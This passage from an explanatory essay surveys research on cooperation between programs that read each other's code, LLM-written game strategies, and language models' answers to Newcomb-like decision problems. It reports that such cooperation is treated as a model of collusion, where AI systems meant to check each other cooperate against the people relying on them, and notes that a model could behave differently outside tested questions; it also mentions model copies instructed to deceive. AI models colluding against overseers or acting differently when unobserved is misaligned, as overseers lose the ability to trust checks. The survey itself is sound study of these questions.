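The other nine depend on an open question about the length of proofs. In one of them, FairBot faces a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. This program cooperates with FairBot because it searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and finds none. To cooperate in return, FairBot would have to prove, within its own limit, that a search of the same length finds nothing, and nobody knows whether such a short proof exists.

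Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. Programs got 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator −1. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and FairBot survived in every one. These results assume that the short proofs in question don't exist. Under the assumption that they do, 95.9 percent of populations reached full cooperation.

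The experimenters also varied how much information each program had about its opponent. Instead of its opponent's source code, a program received a probability for each program it might be facing. It cooperated if the programs it would normally cooperate with had a high enough total probability. The experimenters measured the information by what share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity it removed.

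Cooperation appeared suddenly as the information level rose. When programs required a probability of 80 percent and the information grouped opponents by behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a level of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50 percent, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information grouped opponents by the similarity of their code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they had full information.

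The paper treats this cooperation as a model of collusion, in which AI systems that are supposed to check each other cooperate against the people relying on them. Duclaux and colleagues expect more transparency to have the same effect on advanced language models, but didn't test any. One of their theorems suggests a limit. If each player can change its behaviour without changing what the other sees, the stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection. Someone who can only test a model on sample questions is in roughly this position, because the model could behave differently on any other question.

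### Programs written by language models

Language models can take part in program games by writing the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand such code. They showed each model 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0 percent of the time when comments and informative class names were removed, and 84.2 percent when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. These questions involve no self-reference because the opponent's move is fixed.

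The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the programs played a ten-round game, after which each copy could read its opponent's program and write a new one of its own. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped.

A program could also analyse its opponent's code while it ran. Programs did this most in the first stage, then did it much less and relied more on the record of earlier moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The copies of Kimi K2 still considered their opponents when writing new programs. Another model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9 percent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's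 previous one.

One program, written for a game about collecting coins on a grid, simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best result. But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't use formal verification, so their experiment doesn't test cooperation through Löb's theorem. The model also submits a program to play for it, so when a copy of Kimi K2 compares two programs, it can work out how each would do against a given opponent without predicting which one it will choose. A wrong prediction of its own choice could still distort that comparison, but the experiment didn't test for this.

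### Newcomb-like questions

The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and others published a set of questions in 2024 to test how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark based on them, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and guessing would get 40 percent of them right. A second expert checked every answer, so the highest achievable score should be close to 100 percent. The other 130 questions ask for a model's own views, and researchers used them to measure how training changed Kimi K2.6.

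Anthropic, the developer of Claude, includes the 407 questions in an index of conceptual reasoning, which involves problems where evidence is limited and nobody can practically verify the answer. Models are typically worse at such problems because their training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback.

The 2024 study found that models with better scores on the factual questions were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends. Anthropic has reported the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5. The correlation doesn't show that one-boxing is correct, because higher-scoring models may have learned from more writing by people who favour it.

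The LessWrong post *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* describes an informal check of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. ("Thirder" refers to an unrelated puzzle.) All seven chose one box. The six that also answered the Smoking Lesion problem all chose to smoke, which a simple version of EDT advises against. This combination fits functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of every copy of its own reasoning. When the researchers who trained Kimi K2.6 asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory was correct, both named this theory in all 100 samples.

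The post's author warns that the check used few samples and that the wording may have influenced the answers. It nevertheless includes a useful case, in which the second box holds at most $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the expected payoffs are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 ≈ $1,010

DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4 both calculated roughly these values. DeepSeek switched to taking both boxes, while Grok still took one, which the post calls the more principled choice. Grok had given the higher value to taking both boxes, the option it rejected. In a spurious counterfactual, by contrast, the agent chooses the option with the higher estimate, and that estimate is wrong.

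Newcomb-like questions are poorly suited to finding such errors, because decision theories differ on what the untaken option would bring. Suppose someone in Newcomb's original problem takes one box and finds $1,000,000. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she would have got $1,001,000 by taking both. Under EDT, she should have expected about $1,000 from taking both. Kimi K2.6 gave both kinds of answer in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In a sample from early in training, it expected defection to bring 0 because the copy would defect too. In a sample from the end, it argued that defecting gains one point more whatever the copy does. The value it gave to defection depended on the theory it applied, and neither value is wrong under both theories.

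There is no such dispute about the two banknotes, since the ten pays 10 under every theory. The proposed experiment with the two jobs also avoids the dispute, because the forecast in its prompt doesn't affect the pay.

### Understanding the argument and being misled by it

A model could answer every factual question in DTBench correctly and still misjudge its own options. A model that fails those questions could take the ten without difficulty, because a Löbian argument can't mislead a model that doesn't follow it. Skill at logic doesn't protect Demski's agent at the Troll Bridge, which wades because it accepts every step of a valid proof.

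The Lean proofs show that language models can work with these arguments. But the models were outside the problem they were solving, like Demski and Garrabrant's video-game player. They were reasoning about other programs, and their proofs had no bearing on which action they should take themselves.
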